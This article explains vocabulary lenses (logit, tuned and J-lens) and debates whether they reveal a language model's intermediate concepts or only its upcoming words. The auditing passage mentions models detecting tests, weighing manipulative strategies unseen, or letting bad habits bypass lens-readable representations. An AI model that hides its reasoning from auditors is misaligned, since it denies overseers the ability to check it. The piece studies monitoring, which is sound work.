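# Do vocabulary lenses read a language model's concepts, or only the words it is about to produce?

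## Three ways to read an activation, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a score to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It computes these scores through dozens of layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Vocabulary lenses are a family of interpretability tools that turn the numbers at a middle layer into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. These lists take little computation to produce and are easy to read, but researchers disagree about what they mean. A word near the top may name a concept the model is using, or it may only be an early prediction of the word the model is about to write.

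### One prompt, from tokens to an answer

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which it answers with "8". To answer, the model seems to need the concept "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Spider is an intermediate concept here, and much of the dispute is about whether a lens can find such concepts.

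The model begins by cutting the prompt into tokens, the words or word pieces that it reads and writes. This prompt makes about eleven, one per word. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version starts by looking up a vector of 1,600 numbers for each token in the prompt. From then on the model keeps one vector per token position, and every layer adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write a layer roughly like this, leaving out some rescaling:

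$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "is" can include information from "legs" and "webs". The feed-forward step works on each position separately, and much of the recall of stored facts seems to happen there. An activation is the vector at one position after a given layer. The residual stream is the running sum that later layers read and add to.

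After the last layer, the model rescales the activation at "is" and multiplies it by the unembedding, a fixed matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and "8" gets the highest. This procedure does not require "spider" to score highly at any point. If the model identifies the animal as a spider, the activations must carry that information somewhere, in some form.

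### Lens, probe and dictionary

The logit lens skips the remaining layers. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, the blog post that introduced it, took activations from the middle of GPT-2 and put them straight through the model's final step:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

Here $h$ is the activation after any layer and norm is the model's own final rescaling. There is nothing to train. In GPT-2 the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right part of speech or register, and the list often came close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After "model with 175", for example, the lens showed "million" for a while and then settled on a comma. (The text went on with "billion".)

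It is a little surprising that this works, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, which would make the lens's output gibberish. According to the post, models tend not to do this because each layer computes $x + f(x)$, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinate system, and because the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over one big one.

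Louapre (2026), in *J-Space*, tried the lens on Google's open model Gemma-3-4b with a shortened spider prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At lower layers, the lens returned filler words such as "been" and "not". After layer 26 of 34, "spider" and "legs" appeared among the top tokens, and "eight" followed at layer 29. So the lens showed the unspoken concept here, but only late in the network.

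A supervised probe works from labelled examples. The researcher picks a property, collects activations $z$ for which its value is known, and trains a simple classifier, usually linear:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W_P\,z)$$

To look for spider, one could gather prompts that imply various animals without naming them, label each with its animal, and fit $W_P$ to tell them apart. The probe can succeed even where the model's code for spider looks nothing like the word. However, a probe's high accuracy does not establish that the model uses the property, or even that the probe has read it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found probes that scored above 0.82 on naming an object's colour by relying on how often each answer occurred. A control test identified six such cases.

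A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary. It encodes an activation $x$ as a long list of mostly zero strengths $a$, then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the rebuilding error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the size of $a$, which keeps the number of active entries small. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one SAE feature, a direction in activation space. Zhang and colleagues give typical dictionary sizes of 16 to 128 times the width of the model, which would be 25,600 to 204,800 features for the largest GPT-2. Researchers label the features after training. One way is to put a feature through the unembedding and see which tokens score highest. If they are "Food" and "food", the label is food. SAEs have several flaws. Some entries never activate, broad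 features can crowd out specific ones, and the rebuilt activation is only approximately right.

The three methods therefore differ in how the concepts are chosen. A lens is limited to the model's vocabulary, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no entry of its own. A probe tests for a concept the researcher picked, so the researcher has to suspect it first. An SAE finds whatever directions help to rebuild activations using only a few at a time, which may include concepts no one thought to look for and many that no one cares about.

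### The case against the lens

The sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. A vocabulary lens ranks words by how well an activation matches directions tied to the model's output. The logit lens borrows the output step itself, and the tuned lens, a trained variant, learns to reproduce the model's final next-token prediction.
2. A model can hold and use information in directions that match no output word.
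3. Therefore what a lens shows is whatever happens to line up with the output, and its silence about a concept is no evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Nobody seriously contests the second premise. The original post on the logit lens already warned that activations probably hold information that scores over tokens cannot reveal, and it contained an example. Given a text that says "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens at that position ranked the word low until the very last layers. The model must have kept the word available somewhere in order to copy it. (At the position of the first "plasma" the lens did keep a visible trace of it, so the answer also depends on where one looks.)

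*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states the premise that early activations may hold positional information "mathematically orthogonal to the unembedding matrix". Taken strictly, this is probably too strong. GPT-2's unembedding has 50,257 rows for 1,600 dimensions, and unless some direction is orthogonal to all those rows, any change in the activation changes some tokens' scores. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that the change can spread thinly over thousands of tokens without lifting a recognisable word to the top of the list.

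Nadaf offers more direct evidence. A function vector is the difference between a model's average activation when the prompt includes worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and its average activation without them. Adding the vector back can make the model do the task with no examples in the prompt. In 10 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and 6 models, this worked even though the logit lens could not find the right answer at any layer (the threshold for success was 10% accuracy in both tests). In three others, the lens found the answer but adding the vector did not work. Even for vectors that steered the model with over 90% accuracy, the lens gave incoherent word lists.

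That last result seems to be the stronger evidence for the sceptic. The 10 cases compare steered behaviour with lens readings from unsteered runs, where the answer may not have been present. A small non-linear probe did recover the answer in five of the ten, so the lens missed it in those cases. None of the decoders found it in the other five.

The argument concludes that a lens shows only the output a model is preparing, and that a concept's absence from the lens's readout is no evidence that it is absent from the model. The first claim could be false and the second nearly true if a lens sometimes shows real intermediate concepts but misses most of them.

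How strongly a lens's failure to show a concept counts as evidence that the model lacks it depends on the lens's error rates. Suppose, for illustration, that a lens shows a concept in 70% of the cases where the model holds it and in 5% of the cases where it does not. Failure to show the concept then multiplies the odds that the model holds it by 0.30/0.95, or about a third, which is useful evidence. If the 70% were instead 10%, the factor would be 0.90/0.95, and the failure would be almost no evidence. The real rates will depend on the lens, the layer and the kind of concept.

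### The case for it

The opposing view is that middle layers hold nameable concepts in a form close to the vocabulary. Nanda argues for this from first principles in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Nanda leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's request.

Models can do two or three steps of reasoning before writing anything, so the results of the early steps have to be stored in the residual stream, where later layers can read them. Many computations may use the same result, so using one consistent direction per concept would be efficient, much as programmers keep one interface to shared code.

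Nanda offers two reasons why that direction might lie near a word's output direction. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up basketball as soon as it reads "Jordan", along with Chicago and other facts, before the later words show which fact is needed. In some contexts the model will go on to say "basketball", so the stored concept has to connect to the output direction for that word. Nanda also suggests that training needs a common direction for all the circuits that write and read a concept. Almost any direction would work, but the word's own output direction is a fixed reference, and small pulls towards it add up over many updates while other pulls cancel. Nanda presents this as a best guess and finds it surprising that the plain logit lens works as well as it does.

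Some observations suggest that a lens can show more than the model's final output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which lens readings contained facts that a model had been instructed not to reveal. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" alongside the Chinese answer in the middle layers. A draft of the output would have contained only Chinese. Nanda is cautious about this result because words with the same meaning may have similar directions in both languages, and English tokens may score higher in general.

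The spider prompt is a cleaner example. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the middle layers using the J-lens, a newer lens built from the average effect of an activation on the model's present and later outputs. In Gemma, Louapre saw "Spiders" at the top of the J-lens list from layer 22 to layer 24, where the logit lens did not yet show the animal at all. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* post describes the same for an open Qwen model that answered without written reasoning. Replacing spider with ant inside Claude changed its answer from 8 to 6.

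Nanda's argument also implies that a lens should fail in some cases. A model that writes each digit as a separate token has no single vocabulary entry for twenty-two. And if only one circuit ever reads a concept, nothing pushes that concept towards a shared direction.

### Four things a word on the list might be

The two sides often argue about different claims, because "the lens shows what the model is thinking" can mean several things. The examples below all come from Gurnee and colleagues.

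| What the readout might show | Example | Does the model write it? |
|---|---|---|
| The next token | Partway through copying "crookedly", just after "ook", the last layers show "edly" | Yes, at once |
| A later token | At the start of the second line of a couplet, the lens shows "fight", the rhyme that will end the line | Yes, several words on |
| A concept the model could name if asked | "spider" in the middle layers, before the answer 8 | No |
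| A concept the model uses but does not name | The length of the current line of text, which the model needs in order to break lines in the right place | No |

A single position can supply more than one of these. Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence containing "crookedly". At the token "ook", the lens's top word was "orange" across a range of layers and changed to "edly" only in the final layers. Anyone who looked at just those final layers would have concluded that the lens predicts only the next token.

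The boundaries are not sharp. When the model reads "Jordan", basketball might be a word it will write shortly or a fact it will never mention, and the reading may look the same either way. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a verbalizable representation as one the model is ready to report if asked, whether or not it ever does. Whether a concept counts as nameable therefore depends on how the model represents it during a particular run, which can change with the task. When Claude continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke them at about the right column, so it was keeping track of their length, yet no number words appeared in the J-lens. When it was asked how long the lines were, number words appeared at twenty positions and it answered "46". Claude also correctly supplied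 an adjective ("unacceptable"), but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question asked for the part of speech.

The sceptic is plainly right about readings that show the next token or a later one, since these are output the model is preparing. The dispute is over readings like "spider". The lens did not show the line-length count, even though the model was relying on it, so it would be misleading to treat its absence as evidence that the model wasn't using it.

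This matters most to auditors, who test models for dangerous behaviour. A model might detect that it is being tested, or evaluate a manipulative strategy, without writing about either. Its written reasoning helps for now, because hard problems lead models to write out intermediate steps, but Nanda expects this reasoning to become less reliable as models do more steps internally. A lens appeals to auditors because they do not have to guess in advance what to look for. But they might mistakenly read intent into a word the model was merely about to write, or clear a model just because the lens showed nothing alarming. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the representations their lens can read. They suggest that a sufficiently practised bad habit might bypass those representations, as line-breaking does.

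## What the training objective lets a lens see

The sceptic's first premise is that every vocabulary lens predicts the model's output. That description fits the tuned lens best, because it is trained to do so.

### The tuned lens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) tries to fix the logit lens, which skips the later layers as if they added nothing to the middle-layer activation $h$. This works badly in several models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top word was often just the input token at that position.

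The tuned lens replaces the missing additions with a learned constant $b$. It also has a learned matrix $A$, because the layers of a model do not all use the same coordinates:

$$\text{tuned}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(Ah + b))$$

Each layer gets its own $A$ and $b$. The model stays frozen while training adjusts them to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \text{tuned}(h))\,\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

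Here $p$ is the model's final distribution over the next token, and the expectation is over a large sample of ordinary text. The KL divergence is zero when the lens matches the model, and it grows when the lens gives little probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. Training starts with $A$ as the identity matrix, which leaves $h$ unchanged, and runs for 250 steps.

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to track how a model's next-token prediction develops from layer to layer, and it does this well. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average token probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits, and the tuned lens removed most of that bias. Problems arise when the same readout is used to look for concepts.

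### Why "Mars" comes out as "red"

Two consequences follow from the loss. Both are easier to see without the final rescaling.

Suppose an activation has a component along some direction $d$, with a strength $s$ that averages zero and is independent of the next token and the rest of the activation. If the lens gives $d$ any weight, its scores vary with $s$ while the target does not. Because the KL divergence is convex in the scores, this variation makes the average divergence higher than it would be if the scores stayed at their mean. The best $A$ therefore ignores $d$, except that it may let $d$ shift all the scores equally, since the softmax cancels an equal shift. A model might represent whether a statement is false, but a perfectly trained tuned lens would ignore this if it had no bearing on the next word.

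Now suppose that the activation contains "Mars" and the model is almost certain to answer "red". The loss on this prompt is roughly $-\log q(\text{red})$, where $q$ is the lens's distribution. This loss is one bit if the lens splits its probability evenly between "Mars" and "red", and zero if it puts everything on "red". So training favors an $A$ that turns evidence of Mars into a score for "red". Gurnee and colleagues saw this effect, which they describe as skipping ahead, in Claude. On a prompt that required working out Mars first, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network.

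The derivation needs some qualification because the same $A$ has to work for all text, and the next token after a mention of Mars may be "rover", "is" or, fairly often, "Mars" again. The lens can still give "red" a high score if a "colour wanted" component raises every colour word and the Mars component raises "red" among other words. But the word "Mars" should also get some score, and Gurnee and colleagues did find it at lower ranks in some layers.

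In practice, training also falls short of the ideal. In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the learned matrix was still effectively the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from $b$, which is the same for every input. The lens was mostly correcting for which tokens are common in those layers, so the example of translating Mars into red applies to the middle layers.

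Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. They found the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on, and removed each one from the model itself. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a small open model, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction that strongly affected the lens had little effect on the model, so the lens does not seem to rely on material that the model ignores. But even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This effect is small, but it favours the sceptic because it suggests that the model uses some things the lens has learned to leave out.

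### The logit lens was never trained

This derivation does not apply to the logit lens, which has no training loss of its own. The logit lens decodes the hidden state at the current layer and omits what later layers will add, including the step from Mars to red. If the model stores Mars close to the output direction for "Mars", the logit lens can show that word, and no training loss shifts the reading towards "red".

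The logit lens fails because layers do not fully share a coordinate system, not because of a training objective. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of activations differ more between layers that are further apart, and often change sharply at the final layer. The sceptic can still fairly say that the logit lens is tied to the output.

### What the model's own training puts into an activation

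A language model learns by predicting the next token, so it might seem that its activations should contain little else. But training adds up the loss at every position in a text, and attention lets later positions read earlier activations. If $L_{t'}$ is the loss at position $t'$, the training signal that reaches the activation $h_t$ at position $t$ is

$$\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial L_{t'}}{\partial h_t}$$

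Only the first term concerns the next token. The others reward the model for storing information at position $t$ that helps it predict later tokens. The tuned lens's loss has no such terms.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much these later terms matter by training models without them. They distinguish "pre-caching", where a model computes something now only because it will be useful later, from "breadcrumbs", where the computation that helps with the current token also happens to help later. They found clear pre-caching on a synthetic task. On ordinary text their results pointed more towards breadcrumbs, though pre-caching grew with model size. Pal and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, predicted GPT-J-6B's subsequent tokens from a single activation with over 48% accuracy at some layers.

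This is a good reply to the claim that a next-token predictor can hold only next-token information. It is a weaker reply to sceptics about lenses, who already accept that activations hold more than a lens shows. It also concerns words the model will eventually write, which do not include "spider" in the leg-counting prompt. Still, it suggests that a lens should take later positions into account.

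### The J-lens averages effects

The J-lens does this. Imagine nudging one number in a middle-layer activation and rerunning the rest of the network. The final activation at that position changes slightly, and so do the final activations at later positions. A Jacobian is the table of these changes per unit of nudge, with one column for each number nudged and one row for each number affected. Gurnee and colleagues average such tables over positions $t$, over present and later positions $t'$, and over a thousand text samples of 128 tokens each:

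$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\;t,\;t'\ge t}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $z_{t'}$ is the final activation at position $t'$. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last step:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

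The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity. $J_\ell$ is computed directly from the model's weights and the sample of text, without any optimisation to match a target.

Each token $w$ has its own direction at each layer, $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the token's row of the unembedding with the fixed part of the final rescaling folded in. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that the ranking depends only on the inner products $\langle v_w, h_\ell\rangle$, since the remaining factor is the same for every token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) notes that, because averaging is linear, $v_w$ is also the direction in which a small push raises the token's score fastest on average across contexts.

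Averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the general effect of a nudge with effects peculiar to that prompt. In the leg-counting prompt, a nudge towards spider makes "8" more likely because the prompt asks about legs. In a story about a cellar, the same nudge might make "web" more likely. Each prompt's Jacobian can be written as $J_\ell + S$, where $S$ is the part peculiar to that prompt. The $S$ terms cancel in a large enough average, leaving the nudge's general effect, which is plausibly to make the model more likely to write "spider" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues use this averaging to separate a disposition to say a word from the way the model uses the concept in a particular prompt.

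The cancelling can also hide a concept the model relies on. A sense that "this statement is false" might favour "no" after a question and "however" in an essay, and do nothing in a shopping list. Most of these effects would cancel, even if the model relied on that sense in every case. The line-length count that Claude uses for breaking lines should mainly affect the line-break token, so its J-lens reading should show a line break at most. The J-lens is therefore still tied to output, through average effects on words. The sceptic's first premise holds in this weaker form, but the argument about skipping ahead does not automatically carry over.

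There is little evidence that the J-lens succeeds because it includes effects on later tokens. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured how strongly each position affects each later one in Qwen3-8B, an open model. The strongest effects were on the same position or a neighbouring one, or involved a few positions with unusually wide influence. They then rebuilt the J-lens using only effects on the same position. Across six sets of prompts, the intermediate concept was in the top ten at an average of 17.1 combinations of layer and position, compared with 18.7 for the full J-lens. When they removed same-position effects instead, the average was 15.0. Gurnee and colleagues also report that their qualitative results hold when they leave out effects on later tokens. Most of the difference between the J-lens and the tuned lens must therefore have another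 cause.

### A worked example

A toy model with invented numbers shows what that could be. Its activations have three parts: Mars, red, and "this statement is false". Its vocabulary has three tokens, with these unembedding rows:

$$u_{\text{Mars}} = (1,0,1), \qquad u_{\text{red}} = (0,1,1), \qquad u_{\text{blue}} = (0,0,1)$$

In ordinary text, the Mars part is 1 at one position in a hundred and 0 elsewhere. The falsehood part is 1 or −1 at random, and the red part is still 0 at the layer under study. The later layers copy all three parts, and where the Mars part exceeds 0.5, they add four times the excess to the red part. This addition represents looking up the planet's colour. The example leaves out the final rescaling and any effect on later positions.

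For example, a false statement about Mars has the activation $h = (1, 0, 1)$. The later layers turn it into $(1, 2, 1)$. The three tokens then score 2, 3 and 1, and the model answers "red".

- The logit lens multiplies $h$ by the unembedding directly. The scores are 2, 1 and 1, so "Mars" comes first.
- The tuned lens can match the model perfectly here, with $b = 0$ and an $A$ that sends a Mars part of 1 to $(1, 2, 0)$. It gives "red".
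- For the J-lens, the slope from the Mars part to the red part is 4 at the one position in a hundred where Mars is active and 0 everywhere else. The average is 0.04. So $J_\ell h = (1, 0.04, 1)$, and "Mars" comes first.

| Readout | Mars | red | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's final output | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| Logit lens | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Tuned lens | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| J-lens | 57% | 22% | 21% |

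For a true statement about Mars, $h = (1, 0, -1)$, and every percentage in the table stays the same. The falsehood part adds an equal amount to all three scores, which the softmax cancels. A supervised probe trained on labelled true and false statements would classify every statement correctly from the third number.

The J-lens and the tuned lens differ here because they learn about Mars from different sets of positions. The tuned lens learns what the Mars part means from positions where Mars is active, and there the model outputs "red". The J-lens averages the Jacobian equally over all positions, including the 99% where Mars is absent and a tiny nudge is too weak to trigger the colour lookup. The Jacobian from this prompt alone would have a slope of 4 and give "red" 94% of the probability.

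The logit lens does as well as the J-lens only because the toy model already stores Mars in output coordinates. If this layer stored Mars with its sign flipped and a later layer flipped it back, the logit lens would rank "Mars" last. The J-lens's ranking would not change, since the Jacobian includes the flip.

The J-lens could still rank "red" above "Mars" in this model. This would happen if Mars were active in more than a quarter of the text, because the average slope would then exceed 1. A concept that nearly always leads to the same word may therefore show up in the lens as that word.

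### How different is an effect from a fit?

Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens's objective correlational and their own method causal. Yan and colleagues show that the two can coincide. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the present and later final activations, as a function of the middle-layer activation. The best straight-line prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$, in the least-squares sense, has the slope $\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), then by a result known as Stein's lemma

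$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The left side is the average Jacobian. If the activations were Gaussian, the J-lens would therefore be a regression that predicts final activations rather than next-token probabilities.

Otherwise there is a gap, and Yan and colleagues give a formula for it:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1} - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde f(h)\,r(h)^\top\big]$$

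Here $\tilde f$ is $f$ minus its mean, and $r(h)$ measures how far the distribution of activations departs from a Gaussian around $h$. The gap is large in the toy model, where the least-squares slope from Mars to red is 2 and the average slope is 0.04. This is because a part that is zero 99% of the time has a distribution very far from Gaussian. If real concepts are also mostly inactive, the same may happen in real models.

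Yan and colleagues treat this gap as an error. In Qwen3-8B it shrinks in layers closer to the output, and they use it to help explain why the J-lens gives poor readings in early layers. Treating the gap as an error is reasonable if the aim is to predict final activations. In the toy model, however, the gap alone makes the J-lens return "Mars" where a regression would return "red", so a large gap could be good or bad for someone looking for intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found that their J-lens matched Claude's next-token distribution even less well than the logit lens did through most of the network, and they count this in its favour.

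The regression and the Jacobian also treat the rest of the text differently, which the equation doesn't show. The final activation depends on the whole text, but $h$ comes from only one position. A passage that activates Mars at one position probably mentions planets at others, and a regression may attribute their effects to Mars, whereas the Jacobian holds the other positions fixed. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both caveats when they use Stein's lemma to motivate a related lens.

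The text used to fit a lens can therefore change which word appears, even when the underlying content is the same. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text gave words in different languages for the same activation. An alternative readout built from the unembedding alone found the same dominant feature under both lenses on 77 of 80 prompts. The amount of text seems to matter less, since Gurnee and colleagues' J-lens already beat the other two lenses with ten prompts.

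### The objective and the vocabulary are separate limits

Critics often conflate two complaints: that a lens's training objective targets the wrong thing, and that its output is limited to single tokens. The toy model's falsehood part illustrates the second, because a ranking of "Mars", "red" and "blue" can't show whether a statement is false, whatever the objective.

The falsehood part can still be recovered from the raw logit-lens scores. They were 2, 1 and 1 for the false statement and would be 0, −1 and −1 for the true one, so anyone who knew to look at the score for "blue" could read off the falsehood part exactly. More generally, Gurnee and colleagues find that the J-lens's token directions typically span the whole activation space, so some combination of them can reproduce any activation. The early layers are a partial exception, because their token directions crowd into a much smaller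 subspace. Interventions are needed to determine how much of an activation a few tokens can reproduce.

A short ranked list can miss a concept that changes the token scores. Shifting all the scores equally doesn't change the ranking, and raising many of them slightly usually doesn't either. If a representation of falsehood raised the scores of 10,000 tokens by 0.01 each, the top ten would probably stay the same, but the output of a probe that summed those scores would rise by 100. Gurnee and colleagues expect some abstract concepts to be spread over tokens in this way even when the model represents them as a single direction.

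A concept can also have a name that takes more than one token. Gong and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is the event horizon, and the intermediate concept is a black hole. The J-lens ranked "black" eighth. An auditor seeing that would have to guess whether it referred to a black hole or black coffee. Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" is not enough either, because "hole black" would have the same sum.

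Gurnee and colleagues built a whole-word lens from the activations that precede each word. It can produce "photosynthesis", where the J-lens produces only "phot", but it sometimes skips ahead much as the tuned lens does, which the J-lens mostly avoids.

Some of the J-lens's failures come from neither limit. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or hold something the lens cannot read. *R-lens* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) kept the vocabulary and the averaging but changed how the calculation passes back through the rescaling and feed-forward steps, so that errors build up less. Given a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, this version showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, whereas the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. The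 change gave no improvement on the smallest models tested, and "Japan" at layer 2 might be little more than an association with the word "sushi". But the J-lens missed information that was there, so its failure to show a concept in the early layers is poor evidence that the concept is missing.

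## Readout tests where the hidden concept is known

In 2024, Wendler and colleagues found English words in the middle layers of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, when its prompts were in other languages. In a test like this, researchers can work out which English word to look for before running the model. Later researchers extended the idea beyond translation. They write prompts that require a concept the text doesn't state, choose that concept in advance, and count how often a lens lists it.

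### Six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude with six sets of prompts. Each hidden concept is a single token that appears in neither the prompt nor the model's predicted output. They looked for it at one chosen position in each prompt. Most of the examples below come from similar sets that Blank and colleagues wrote to test their R-lens, and the arithmetic example is Nanda's.

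| Set | Example | Hidden concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars |
| Association | Strangers whisper and hold up their phones whenever a woman shops | fame |
| Order of operations | (3 + 4) × 2 | seven |
| Multilingual | "lo opuesto de 'grande' es" ("the opposite of 'big' is") | small |
| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog |
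| Typo | A sentence ending in "resturant" | restaurant |

The first three sets come closest to the disputed case, where the model uses a concept that it does not write. In the other sets, "dog" is a word the model will probably write at the end of the next line, so finding it shows only that a lens can detect a later token. "Small" is a translation of the answer, and "restaurant" is what the prompt's writer meant.

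A lens recovers a concept at cutoff $k$ if the concept is among its top $k$ tokens at any layer. The fraction of concepts it recovers is called pass@k. To get one number per lens, Gurnee and colleagues plot pass@k against $\log k$ and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $r_i$ is the best rank that concept $i$ reaches at any layer, and $K$ is the largest cutoff, the area is roughly

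$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\log r_i}{\log K}\right)$$

With $K = 1000$, for example, a concept scores 1 if it reaches first place, two thirds if it peaks at tenth and one third if it peaks at hundredth. An area of 0.5 could mean that half the concepts came first and the others never appeared, or that every concept peaked at about rank 32, so it is not a hit rate of 50%.

The J-lens had the largest area on all six sets. Its lead over the untrained logit lens was large on four sets but modest on multihop and association, two of the three that matter most for the dispute. The tuned lens trailed both, and on association and poetry it recovered almost nothing. The reading position in those two sets is a full stop or a line break, where the next token has little to do with the hidden concept, so a lens trained to predict the next token is unlikely to show that concept.

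When Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses on agreement with the model's own next-token distribution, the order reversed. The tuned lens, which was the worst of the three at finding hidden concepts, was the best at every depth on this measure, though in early layers mostly because of its constant $b$. The J-lens was the worst through most of the network.

The J-lens improves on the logit lens mainly in earlier layers. On a prompt about the colour of Mars, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but before about 58% of the way through the network it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". This is one of six prompts that the researchers picked to illustrate how the other lenses fail. In later layers the two lenses increasingly agree. Because pass@k counts a concept found at any layer, a late find counts as much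 as an early one. Nanda therefore thinks the scores may miss some of the J-lens's practical value in earlier layers.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why the J-lens outperforms the logit lens. Nanda reads Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of variants as showing that J-lenses restricted to a single position only mildly beat the logit lens, which would mean effects on later tokens explain most of the gap. Gurnee and colleagues describe the variants as fairly consistent, and later tokens also played a small role in Yan and colleagues' counts in Qwen3-8B. The difference may depend on the model or the scoring.

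### Replications on open models

*The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, gives results for the same six sets on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model. The tutorial fitted its J-lens on only 100 Wikipedia passages and included no tuned lens. The areas were as follows.

| Set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 |
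| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens again did better than the logit lens on all six tests, though neither found much on association and poetry. The lenses may have failed there, or a model this small may not plan rhymes or infer "fame". The J-lens's advantage was concentrated in the middle of the network. It ranked the hidden concept higher than the logit lens did in only 16% of cases in the early layers, but in 60% at its best layer, the 17th of 24.

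One of the tutorial's examples shows why these readings need careful interpretation. Given the French for "the season after summer is", the J-lens put "season" near the top at layers 16 and 17, where the logit lens ranked it below 999th. But "season" only translates a word in the prompt. The more relevant word is "autumn", which the J-lens ranked ninth at layer 20. The model then favoured "année" (year) at 67% and gave "automne" 2%, so the lens found the right answer even though the model was about to get the question wrong. However, "automne" was still the model's fourth choice, so the reading may have reflected the small chance that the model would produce that word.

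Nanda had more mixed results with Qwen 3.6 27B, a much larger model, using newly written prompts and a J-lens fitted on 25 passages. The multilingual and typo results replicated. The association test scored poorly, but Nanda counts it as a success because only one word per passage counted as correct and related words ranked well. That is reasonable, but Nanda made this judgement after seeing the lists. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda says may be due to experimenter error or a weaker model.

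The multihop result was ambiguous because the lens may have picked up the upcoming answer rather than an intermediate concept, a problem that affects readout tests in general. Nanda suspects that pairs such as France and Paris are linearly related inside the model. If their output directions are similar, a model preparing to output "Paris" will also raise the score of "France", even if it never used France as an intermediate step. A readout alone cannot rule this out, but interventions in Claude count against it.

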